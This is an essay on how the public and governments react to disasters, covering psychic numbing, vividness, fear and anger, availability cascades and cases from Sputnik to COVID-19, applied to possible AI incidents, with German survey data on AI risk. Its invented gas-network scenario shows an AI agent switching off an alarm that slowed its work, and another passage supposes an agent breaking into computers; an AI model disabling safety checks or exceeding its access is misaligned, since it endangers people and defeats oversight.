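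Psychic numbing is the related idea that people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, revisits a well-known experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues. People in the original study preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Since the number saved is the same, the larger total at risk seems to have made each life count for less. But people may have been responding to proportions, because saving 41% of a group looks like more progress against a problem than saving 2%.

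The evidence for the identifiable victim effect has since weakened considerably. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 work and found no support for it. Whether the victim was identifiable explained essentially none of the variation in their results (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%). Kogut and Ritov reported in 2005 that the effect was limited to single victims, but a close replication of one of their experiments, with 2,003 Americans, also found no difference.

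Individual victims may still matter a great deal after an AI incident, because their families can campaign. A bereaved mother can sue, testify to a committee, phone a senator's office every week and give interviews to reporters. The families of the 67 victims of the Washington air crash had this kind of political influence, and it did not depend on strangers caring more about one victim than about all 67.

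### Does vividness persuade?

Vividness is how concrete, emotionally striking and easily pictured a piece of information is. Most people assume that vivid information is more persuasive, and a few results are consistent with this. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, which include terrorism. This is probably because "terrorism" is easier to picture than "all causes".

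In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on vividness and found that most showed no advantage for vivid messages over dull ones with the same content. Concrete wording and pictures made little consistent difference. Stories about individual cases did better, and often outweighed statistics on how common such cases were. Taylor and Thompson suspected that part of the effect did not show up in the laboratory, because a participant with only one message to read will attend to it even if it is dull, while a person looking through the news can skip it.

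Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have since found that stories don't always persuade people more than statistics do. Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss concluded in 1997 that statistical evidence was on average slightly more persuasive than narrative. In 2020 Traci Freling and colleagues found that the difference depended on how emotionally engaged people were. Statistics were more persuasive when little was at stake, but stories were more persuasive when the threat was severe or concerned people's own health.

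So there is little reason to think that vivid details make every message about risk more convincing. It is much safer to say that people notice and remember dramatic events, and that a story about a serious personal threat can outweigh statistics. The vividness of an AI incident probably matters most for getting people's attention, before anyone has drawn a lesson from the incident.

### Fear and anger

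Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued that fear and anger should be treated separately because each involves a different interpretation of events. Fear goes with uncertainty and a lack of control, while anger goes with being sure what happened and believing that someone could have acted otherwise. Early research on emotion and judgement, as *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments* explains, mostly sorted feelings into positive and negative, which would group fear and anger together.

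In November 2001 Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff tested this on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. They prompted some to dwell on what frightened them about the attacks of 11 September and others on what angered them. The frightened group gave higher estimates of future risks and planned more precautions than the angry group. It was also more supportive of strengthening ties with Muslim countries and less supportive of deporting foreigners without valid visas.

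Angry people were only relatively calm. On average, participants put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about 20%, which was far too high. The results also come from weeks when almost every American had strong feelings about the same event, so the effects may differ after a smaller event.

Another experiment appears to contradict this one. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe work by Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman on "outrage", which compared radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a gas that seeps naturally into basements. When the risks were identical, people saw the nuclear waste as much more threatening. Moving from radon to nuclear waste raised their sense of threat almost as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk itself. But nuclear waste differs from radon in more than how angry it makes people. Somebody else creates it and imposes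 it on them, and they may not trust that person's assurances. The experiment therefore shows that blame can make a risk feel larger, but it doesn't separate the effect of anger from that of fear.

Whether an AI incident makes people angry or afraid may affect what response they want. If a company ignored its own staff's warnings about a chatbot and a child died, parents can be angry with the company and may want damages and punishment. If an AI agent breaks into other computers and its developer cannot explain why, people have less reason to be angry and more reason to be afraid, so they may want limits on every similar system. One incident can easily provoke both anger and fear, and the balance may shift when investigators publish their findings.

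### How alarm spreads

Hardly anyone witnesses an AI incident. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed a framework, the social amplification of risk, for how news of a hazard reaches the public. They compared the news to an electronic signal that passes through a series of stations, such as scientists, agencies, reporters, campaigners and friends. Each station selects part of the message, interprets it and passes it on, amplified or weakened. The public's reaction then has further effects, including lost sales, lawsuits, new rules and suspicion of similar technologies, which can spread to people and companies that had no part in the original event.

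Heavy coverage, dramatic presentation, open disputes between experts and high signal value all tend to amplify the signal. But social amplification is hard to refute as a theory, because it can explain alarm by saying the stations amplified the risk and calm by saying they dampened it. It is more useful for deciding what to examine than for predicting how people will react.

Amplification can happen without an accident. In the 1970s, biologists warned that recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources) might be dangerous, and they held back from some experiments. By one account, they first won praise for their sense of responsibility. Then the debate became heated, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Eventually the scientists themselves came under attack.

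Attempts to calm people can backfire. Discussing an unlikely risk raises people's concern even when most of what they hear is trustworthy reassurance, according to research that Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite. The two scholars think discussion makes the danger easier to picture. An AI company that keeps explaining why its model could not have caused a disaster may make such a disaster easier for its customers to imagine.

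In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a process they called the availability cascade. Somebody voices a fear, others repeat it, and the repetition makes it come to mind more easily. The fear then seems more plausible, so still more people repeat it. They identified two reasons people join in. Some know little about the subject and reasonably treat other people's opinions as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they do not want to look callous or foolish.

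A simple example shows how far the first motive can spread a mistake. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each person has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time. People speak in turn, and each trusts their own hunch unless the earlier opinions outweigh it. If the first two both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own hunch is "safe", because it is two hunches against one. Everyone after her faces the same choice and gives the same answer, so forty people may end up agreeing because of two hunches. If the technology is safe, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two speakers are both wrong and everyone after them repeats the mistake.

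Kuran and Sunstein also described "availability entrepreneurs", activists or officials who deliberately try to start a cascade. Their examples included the alarm in the late 1970s over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump. They thought the alarm was far greater than the evidence of harm justified.

However, a cascade can spread a true belief just as well as a false one. In the example above, the first two speakers are more likely to both be right than to both be wrong. A cascade can also keep a group calm about a real danger, because people who hear no one else express worry may take the silence as evidence of safety or fear looking hysterical. An incident that makes them all feel free to speak would then correct the group's mistake.

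### How alarm fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle" in an essay about the American environmental movement. A problem may be serious for years while only experts and a few campaigners care about it. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it quickly. Next they learn what a solution would require, which often includes sacrifices by people who benefit from the existing arrangement. Some get discouraged, some find the subject threatening, and others get bored. Attention moves to another problem, and for a long time the old one attracts it only occasionally.

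Downs thought the problems most prone to this typically hurt a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit many other people, and aren't exciting enough to hold an audience once the novelty has gone. Deaths linked to chatbots fit this description fairly well. Large-scale job loss would fit it less well if it hurt enough people for long enough, because those people would not need the news to remind them of it.

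Downs generalised his cycle from a few cases in an essay, and many issues do not follow it neatly. He expected environmental concern to fade more slowly than concern about most other issues. He also pointed out that governments often create agencies and programmes while the public is alarmed, and that these tend to survive after the public has moved on. A few months of fear can therefore have effects that last for decades, as long as officials act before the fear fades.

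### An invented incident

Suppose an AI agent manages the pressure in a city's gas network. One night in January it closes a set of valves, and 60,000 homes lose their heating for eleven hours. Four people die of cold, including an 81-year-old retired bus driver. Engineers discover that the agent had switched off an alarm that was slowing its work.

Deaths from cold are not usually news. In the figures that Lichtenstein and colleagues used, cold killed about 330 Americans a year, but the Eugene newspaper did not report one such death in the 184 days studied. The gas failure gets national coverage because the cause is strange and there is footage of families sleeping in a school gym. If an ice storm had struck on the same night, many people would have blamed the ice, and coverage might have stopped.

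Within a few days, people in other cities are asking whether an AI runs their heating. An engineer says on television that the chance of a repeat in any one city is 1 in 100,000 each winter. Most viewers had never thought about the possibility, so they come away thinking that it could happen to them. Some also become uneasy about the AI system that books appointments at their hospital, though it shares only the name of the technology with the gas controller.

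Two other utilities then switch off their agents as a precaution. Their managers know nothing that the public doesn't, but outsiders take the decision as a sign of inside knowledge, and nine more utilities follow. Mayors sign an open letter asking for a ban. A few of them privately think it goes too far, but none wants to have refused to sign if another city loses its heat.

In the third week, a newspaper obtains an email in which a manager at the gas company dismissed a warning about the alarm. Coverage turns to the manager. People are furious, but they call for a fine and a resignation, and some decide that AI is safe enough if a more careful company runs it. Without the email, people would have been left wondering why the agent disabled the alarm, and they might have gone on worrying about every similar system.

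By April the utilities calculate that returning to human operators would add $9 a month to the average gas bill. Support for a permanent ban drops, and news coverage shifts to a flood in another state. A year later, hardly anyone outside the city mentions the failure in polls. If the legislature created an inspection office in February, its forty inspectors are still visiting control rooms, but if the bill was still in committee in April, it has probably not advanced.

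## Did public fear drive the mobilisations of the past?

In the invented gas failure, fear came first and legislators reacted to it. Many accounts of Sputnik and of 11 September 2001 describe the same sequence, and opinion polls from the time provide a way to check it. If public fear drove a mobilisation, polls should show that people were frightened before officials committed to a response. The check is imperfect because politicians can also react to fear that they expect or wrongly believe exists.

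### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit, a 184-pound metal ball with a radio transmitter inside. The launch hurt nobody, but strategists worried that a rocket that could lift a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* gives the traditional account, in which the launch had a "Pearl Harbor" effect on public opinion.

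Surveys from the time fit that account badly. The social psychologist Donald Michael gathered them for a government seminar a year after the launch, and made the case again in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1960. The seminar's record, International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), includes a poll by the Opinion Research Corporation in which 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind. Another 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. When Gallup polled people in Washington and Chicago, only half saw the satellite as a blow to American prestige, and 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance. In Minnesota, 65% believed that their country could put up a satellite of its own within 30 days. (It took almost four months.)

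Many Americans barely knew what Sputnik was. Six months before the launch, half had never heard of an earth satellite. By the middle of 1958 more than 90% had, according to RussianSpaceWeb, but in Baltimore the share who had a realistic idea of what a satellite was stayed near 17%. An Associated Press reporter in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, found that people typically responded with a grin and a joke. Michael concluded that any trauma "occurred in Washington and not among the general public".

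Several of these polls covered only one city or state, and the questions Michael reported were about prestige and technology, not whether people were afraid. Polls about the first satellite would also miss any later change in mood. In Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments* (2017), Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, says that the first launch caused more excitement than fear. He thinks the mood changed after the Soviets launched a much heavier satellite with a dog aboard on 3 November, and again after the first American attempt exploded on live television on 6 December.

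Some evidence points the other way, even for October. The United States Information Agency informally analysed opinion less than two weeks after the launch, and NASA's summary of that analysis refers to "near-hysteria" in the United States. President Eisenhower told his National Security Council on 7 November that he had received information that fear had pervaded the population. But Michael thought Washington was getting its picture of the public from newspapers, so such reports may be better evidence of what officials believed than of what most people felt.

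The alarm among politicians is much easier to document. According to one of his aides, Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, began planning an inquiry on the night Sputnik was launched. The public furor took several days to build, while opinion-makers worked out what the satellite meant, according to NASA's history of the period. HistoryNet recounts that another aide advised Johnson that the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water" and make him president. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that politicians and journalists generated the crisis, some out of sincere worry and some because Eisenhower now looked vulnerable. In a review of his book, *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment*, Wang (2016) found the argument convincing and quoted its phrase "a press and political panic".

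The US government's response to Sputnik was large and quick. Eisenhower appointed a science adviser within five weeks. In 1958 the government created the agency now called DARPA, which funds military research, in February, passed a law funding science education in September, and opened NASA in October. Defence spending rose by about $2 billion, according to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*. Eisenhower thought the extra money unnecessary. Photographs from secret U-2 spy flights had shown him that the Soviet missile programme was not far ahead, but he could not say so without exposing the flights.

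Some of this was under way before Sputnik's launch. In April 1957 Eisenhower had appointed the Gaither Committee, which went on to urge an extra $3–5 billion a year for defence. His education secretary later recalled that the decision to shift the school programme towards mathematics and science also came before the launch. The satellite gave both plans a much better chance of being adopted.

Public opinion still mattered, because Eisenhower's critics claimed to speak for it. His approval in Gallup's polls fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, though a faltering economy and the fight over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, contributed. He gave way to people who said the country was afraid, and he seems to have half believed them. The public never shared their enthusiasm for the space race. *Public Opinion Polls and Perceptions of US Human Spaceflight* shows that majorities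 through the 1960s thought the Apollo programme was not worth its cost, except in one poll around the time of the 1969 moon landing.

### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island nuclear accident alarmed the public in 1979. On 28 March a valve at the plant stuck open, instruments indicated to the operators that it had closed, and part of the reactor core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Studies have found no detectable effect on anyone's health.

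At Three Mile Island, official alarm came before the largest public reaction. The plant's owner at first said there was no danger. On the third day, after the regulator had contradicted the company, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. That covered a few thousand people, but roughly 140,000 left. Many said afterwards that they left because of the conflicting statements, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. The accident took up 40% of evening news time in the first week.

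Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than forty polls from the months after the accident. In one, 41% of Americans were "deeply disturbed" and 12% were "extremely worried" about their own or their family's safety; in the East, 22% were extremely worried. Harris pollsters repeatedly asked whether people favoured building more nuclear plants.

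| When Harris asked | Lead of supporters over opponents, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 |
| Shortly after it | 1 |
| August 1979 | 19 |
| January 1980 | 12 |

Support had mostly recovered by August. It fell again at the end of October, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and opponents briefly outnumbered supporters. Nothing new had happened at the plant, so the report and the coverage it received are the most likely cause of the second drop.

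Other answers hardly changed. The share calling nuclear plants very or somewhat safe was 64% in October 1978 and 67% the week after the accident. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* describes a Cambridge Reports poll in which only 23% wanted to close every plant. Most people had already turned against having a nuclear plant in their own community by October 1978. The reaction may have been mild because people could interpret the accident either way. Supporters of nuclear power noticed that the emergency systems had worked, while opponents thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

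President Carter appointed the commission two weeks after the accident. The regulator then changed operator training, control-room design and emergency planning, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The industry set up its own inspection body. *Lessons from Three Mile Island* credits the public with successfully demanding more regulation. Public pressure plausibly explains the speed of the inquiry, since a president could hardly have ignored a week of such coverage. But the content of the reforms closely followed the engineers' findings, for example that operators couldn't tell the core was losing water.

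*Lessons from Three Mile Island* argues more persuasively that the size of an accident explains little about the reaction to it. Some earlier American reactor accidents had killed people but drawn far less attention. In January 1961, for instance, an explosion at a small Army reactor in Idaho killed three men.

The long-term effect of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident on public opinion is harder to establish. Opposition to new plants grew strongly in the early 1980s, but the sociologist Eugene Rosa, who analysed 26 years of polls, linked much of that growth to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*. He thought the far deadlier Chernobyl accident of 1986 had little effect on American opinion. Gallup instead attributes the rise in opposition to local plants between 1976 and 1986 to both accidents. Neither explanation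 is secure because there were so few polls between those years.

### The Day After

The television film *The Day After* is a good test of whether vivid images of mass death are enough to change policy. In the drama, which the ABC network broadcast on 20 November 1983, nuclear war destroys Kansas City and the survivors in a nearby town sicken and die. Estimates of the audience run from 80 million to about 100 million. Arms Control Today's article "The Day After" describes the audience as a record at the time for a film made for television. ABC followed the film with a live discussion that included the secretary of state, George Shultz.

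*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) found very little change in political attitudes after the film, though many people had expected it to turn opinion against the arms race. The researchers telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Because the study was so quick, no other news could intervene, but people also had no time to talk the film over or have second thoughts.

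Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. They asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help to prevent it. They argue that the national polls had wrongly given the impression that the film had no effects. The two studies are compatible, because a film can make people think about nuclear war more often without changing what they want the government to do about it, particularly when nearly everyone already opposed nuclear war.

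President Reagan asked to see the film at Camp David a month before it aired, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Reagan did give a warmer speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles.

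The case for the film's influence is weaker than that sequence suggests. In the same diary entry, which Mental Floss quotes at greater length, Reagan wrote that the lesson was to do everything possible "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war. A supporter of new missiles could have written the same thing. American missiles began arriving in West Germany three days after the broadcast, as planned. In the autumn of 1983, the Soviet Union also shot down a Korean airliner, and NATO held an exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for war. It is hard to separate the film's effect on Reagan from the effects of those events. If the film did contribute, it did so through Reagan's own feelings, because the polls show little sign that a newly frightened public was pressing him.

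### 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September are the best case for the popular account. They killed 2,977 people, not counting the hijackers, and public fear rose immediately. In April 2000, 24% of Americans told Gallup they were very or somewhat worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism. The figure was 58% on the evening of the attacks and 59% in early October. The share who told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem also rose from almost nothing to 46%, so the issue became more salient as well as more worrying.

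Congress authorised military force within a week of the September 11 attacks. In late October it passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 357 to 66 in the House. Those margins suggest that few members thought it safe to be seen hesitating. In November Congress created a federal agency to screen air passengers.

Even in the response to the September 11 attacks, the effect of public fear is hard to isolate. Members of Congress had fled the Capitol that morning, and one of the hijacked planes was probably heading for it or for the White House. They had reason to act both because they were afraid for themselves and because they answered to frightened voters. Parts of the government had also been alarmed for months or years before the attacks. A commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman had proposed a homeland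 security agency in February 2001, but hardly anyone outside Washington noticed.

Public fear also subsided before the government reorganised. By late November 2001 the share of people worried about becoming a victim had fallen to 35%. The White House resisted a new cabinet department until June 2002, and announced its support for one on the day an FBI lawyer told senators about warnings her agency had missed. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security that November, more than a year after public fear peaked. Criticism of the government's failures and competition between the parties explain the timing better than public fear does.

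Officials also helped to sustain the fear. From March 2002 the government published a colour-coded alert level. Brigitte Nacos, Yaeli Bloch-Elkon and Robert Shapiro found in *Selling Fear* (2011) that television networks gave great prominence to increases in the level and much less to decreases. Viewers could therefore hear several times a year that the danger had grown, but seldom that it had passed.

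### Deaths on the roads

The best-known attempt to measure fear by what people did also concerns the autumn of 2001. Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who studies how people judge risk, argued in 2004 that Americans who avoided flying drove instead, and that some died as a result. He compared fatal crashes in October, November and December 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years. All three months were above average, and he estimated the excess at 353 deaths, more than the 246 passengers and crew aboard the four hijacked planes. Traffic had also grown, most of all on rural interstate highways, where people who would otherwise have flown would be driving. In 2006 he extended the calculation to a full year and raised the estimate to about 1,500 deaths.

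A five-year average gives only a rough estimate of how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks, because weather, the economy and traffic volume all affect road deaths. In 2009, the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon adjusted for such factors and got a much larger figure, 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001. Their result supports the claim that road deaths rose, but it doesn't show that people who were afraid to fly accounted for the rise.

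A rough calculation suggests that a switch from flying to driving could have caused at most about 300 deaths. Americans flew something like 20 billion fewer domestic passenger-miles in those three months than a year earlier, and about 1.5 people died for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled on American roads. The calculation assumes that a driver alone in a car replaced every lost mile. The true number would be lower because many people cancelled their trips, families shared cars, and interstates are safer than the average road. Gigerenzer's first estimate is therefore near or above the maximum, and the figure from Blalock and his colleagues is more than three times the maximum.

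Other researchers found more direct signs of a cause besides the switch from flying to driving. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan reported in 2004 that deaths had risen most on local roads, which few people use as a substitute for flying. In 2009 Jenny Su and colleagues found that the increase was concentrated in the Northeast, and that citations for alcohol or drugs in fatal crashes had also risen. They suggested that stress was making people near the attacks drive worse. Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 with a comparison of states. Driving had increased most in states close to New York and in those with many highways and cars, and fatal crashes had increased along with it.

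After bombs on commuter trains killed 191 people in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but Alejandro López-Rousseau found no increase in driving or in fatal crashes. People who feel dread can stay at home, or they can go back to normal within weeks.

It is fairly safe to say that many Americans avoided planes in late 2001 and that road deaths rose. New security queues also put some of them off flying. In the first three months, probably no more than the low hundreds died because they were afraid to fly. Even if the toll was that low, fear changed what many people did, and nobody has found anything comparable for Sputnik.

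### Anthrax and COVID-19

A week after the September 11 attacks, somebody began posting letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations, and later to two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The public was fairly calm, considering how recent the attacks were. Only about a third of Americans told Gallup in October that they were worried about being exposed.

Congress was closer to the danger than most of its voters. One Senate office building stayed shut for three months. In June 2002 a law on preparing for biological attacks passed with a single vote against it in the two chambers combined. Civilian spending on biodefence went from less than $1 billion in 2001 to roughly $4 billion in 2002, and it stayed far above its old level. A further law in 2004 set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments. Officials who had been warning about biological weapons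 since the 1990s had plans ready. Most of the money was for defence against foreign terrorists, although the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was an American scientist at an Army laboratory. (A review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it.)

COVID-19 killed about 1.2 million Americans, compared with five killed by the anthrax letters. Fear was widespread at the start, even though President Trump publicly played down the danger. In April 2020, 45% of Americans named the virus as the country's most important problem, almost exactly the share that had named terrorism in October 2001.

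Congress approved about $2 trillion in relief in March 2020, and the government paid for vaccines that arrived within a year. But a response counts as a mobilisation here only if the change lasts, and comparatively little of the emergency response did. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, and Congress funded very little of it. Senators from both parties wanted a commission like the one that investigated 11 September, but Congress left it out of the modest preparedness law it passed in December 2022. In 2023 Congress let parts of the main law on public health emergencies expire. By the autumn of 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws that limited the powers of health officials.

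The anthrax letters and the pandemic involved many of the same agencies and some of the same vaccines and stockpiles. One reason for the contrast is that the pandemic divided the parties. In a Pew Research Center survey from July 2020, 85% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans called the virus a major threat to public health. Another reason is that people came to resent the response itself. School closures and vaccine mandates affected nearly everyone, whereas most people never noticed a stockpile of anthrax vaccine. By 2022 many voters wanted to stop thinking about the pandemic, and a proposal for new emergency powers would have reminded them of those used during it.

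COVID-19 also lacked an enemy in the ordinary sense. After 11 September, people could picture somebody planning the next attack, but the next pandemic would have no planner unless it came from a laboratory or a weapon. Nobody has properly tested any of these explanations, and they may all be partly right.

### When events change policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied such differences more systematically in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He then compared what Congress did after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

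Events of this kind reliably attracted attention, but whether policy changed depended heavily on who was already working on the problem. Earthquakes have a community of seismologists and engineers who bring proposals about research and building codes to hearings. Hurricanes did more damage, but no comparable group worked on them, so Congress mostly talked about relief money. Organised groups for and against nuclear power spent the hearings after Three Mile Island arguing over what the accident meant.

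The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill illustrates how much preparation can matter. Congress had been deadlocked over liability for oil spills for about fifteen years when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The spill killed no people directly, but it killed vast numbers of seabirds, and pictures of it were widely seen. In August 1990 Congress passed a law whose main ideas had been circulating for years. The spill had made it very hard for opponents to keep blocking them.

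In most of the mobilisations above, too, there was already a plan or people ready to draft one. Eisenhower's education secretary had a plan, the Hart-Rudman commission had proposed a homeland security agency, and biodefence officials had a list of things to buy. After Chernobyl, governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months because an international agency with the right experts was already there to draft them. By contrast, *The Day After* was not accompanied by a bill. The nuclear freeze movement did have a proposal, but the president opposed it.

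COVID-19 shows that having a plan isn't enough, since the White House had a detailed one in 2021. The pandemic also fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly, because it lasted for years and affected every place at once. In 2021 he and three colleagues argued that the idea needed revising to cover such long crises.

Birkland's account shares a weakness with most explanations of this kind. Researchers usually identify the organised group and the ready proposal after the law has passed. Washington has proposals for nearly everything, so researchers who look for an earlier one will generally find it. His comparison of earthquakes with hurricanes is more convincing than any single case, because it includes events that led to little change.

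### The cases compared

The table gives American deaths and the American response.

| Event | Deaths | Measured public reaction | What government did, and when | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | 0 | 13% thought the country dangerously behind | New science and space agencies, education law, about $2 billion more for defence, within a year | Alarm among politicians and journalists; wide public fear doubtful |
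| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None detected | 41% "deeply disturbed"; support for new plants fell sharply, then partly recovered | Inquiry in two weeks; lasting changes to regulation | Conflicting official statements, then mass departure |
| *The Day After*, 1983 | 0 (fiction) | Little change in political attitudes; some evidence of other effects | Nothing clearly due to the film | The president's own reaction came before the broadcast |
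| 11 September 2001 | 2,977 | Worry about becoming a victim rose from 24% to 58%, then fell to 35% by late November | War authorised in a week, surveillance law in six weeks, new department in 14 months | Some officials had warned for years; most officials and the public took fright together |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | About a third worried about exposure | Biodefence law in nine months; spending rose several times over | Experts had warned for years; Congress was itself a target |
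| COVID-19, from 2020 | About 1.2 million | 45% named it the top problem in April 2020 | Vast emergency spending at once; little lasting preparation | Public fear ran ahead of the president's statements |

The number of deaths is a very poor guide to the last two columns of the table. The event with by far the most deaths left less lasting preparation than the anthrax letters did, and Sputnik led to new institutions without hurting anyone. Public fear is a somewhat better guide, but it was at most modest after Sputnik in 1957 and very high in 2020. Alarm inside government and existing proposals accompanied every lasting change in the table. That alarm sometimes helped to frighten the public, as at Three Mile Island, and after Sputnik officials may have imagined much of the public fear they were responding to.

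Six cases can't establish a rule, and these six are a biased selection. People still discuss most of them because a response followed, so the table includes few events that frightened the country for a month and led to nothing. It also can't show what officials would have done in 2001 if the public had stayed calm. Fear probably matters most in speeding up action and silencing opponents, as the Senate's vote on the Patriot Act suggests, but the evidence that it determines what government builds is much weaker.

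## How do people rate AI on the scales used for other dangers?

Psychologists have studied how people perceive nuclear power for decades, but most research on how people see AI is recent. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 papers and reports on public attitudes and found that more than half came out in 2023 or 2024. Polls usually ask whether people worry about AI. A few research teams have instead borrowed from the psychometric paradigm, asking people to rate many AI scenarios on several qualities, which gives a better idea of which uses seem dangerous and why.

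### Seventy-one scenarios

Some of the most detailed ratings come from Germany. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people who resembled the German population in age, gender, education and employment. Each person read 15 statements about what AI might do within ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71. They rated how likely each one was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

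| In ten years, AI ... | Likely | Risky | Useful | Good or bad overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 67 | −28 | −51 |
| determines warfare | 24 | 66 | −23 | −51 |
| administers justice | −29 | 65 | −26 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −14 | −34 |
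| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| drives cars by itself | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| helps me with my tasks | 39 | 2 | 29 | 18 |
| Average of all 71 | 13 | 35 | −5 | −20 |

Participants rated only three scenarios below zero for risk: AI being funny, making valuable art and keeping elderly people company. Apart from crime, the scenarios they rated riskiest mostly involved AI watching people, fighting wars, judging defendants in court or making political decisions. People affected by these uses would have little choice about it, and involuntary exposure was one of the classic qualities of a dreaded hazard.

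The destruction of humanity ranked only 28th of 71 scenarios for perceived risk, behind AI that writes the news independently. Participants thought humanity's destruction unlikely, which may have lowered its score, but they thought AI judges even less likely and still gave them one of the highest risk scores. Across all the scenarios, expected likelihood and perceived risk were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.15).

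The ranking is only a rough guide. On average, participants rated the destruction of humanity as more useful than AI art that sells for money (−29 against −38), though presumably few of them believed this. The median participant completed the questionnaire, which included 75 ratings, in 9.8 minutes, or less than eight seconds per rating. Some people may have answered from a general feeling, and others may have confused the ends of the scale. Brauner and colleagues accept that their method records quick impressions rather than careful assessments. The gap in rated risk between criminal misuse and extinction is also small, at about two-thirds of a step on the original six-point scale.

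Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96.5% of the variation in overall judgement across the 71 scenarios. Each extra point of risk went with a judgement 0.49 points worse, and each extra point of benefit with one 0.67 points better. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different weights, 0.50 and 0.71.) AI in warfare was rated 66 for risk and −23 for benefit, which gives a predicted judgement of −0.49 × 66 + 0.67 × (−23), or about −48. The actual average was −51.

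Part of that fit comes from averaging the answers of about 230 people for each scenario, as in the older studies of dread. People also tended to rate riskier scenarios as less useful (a correlation of −0.52), as the affect heuristic predicts. One good or bad feeling about a scenario could therefore have produced all three answers, so the fit doesn't show that people add up risks and benefits.

### Experts and the public

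The same team put the 71 scenarios to 119 academic AI experts in *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024). *AI & Society* published the comparison in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. These averages are from the 2024 preprint.

| Average over the 71 scenarios | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risky | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Useful | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Good or bad overall | −19.7 | −4.0 |

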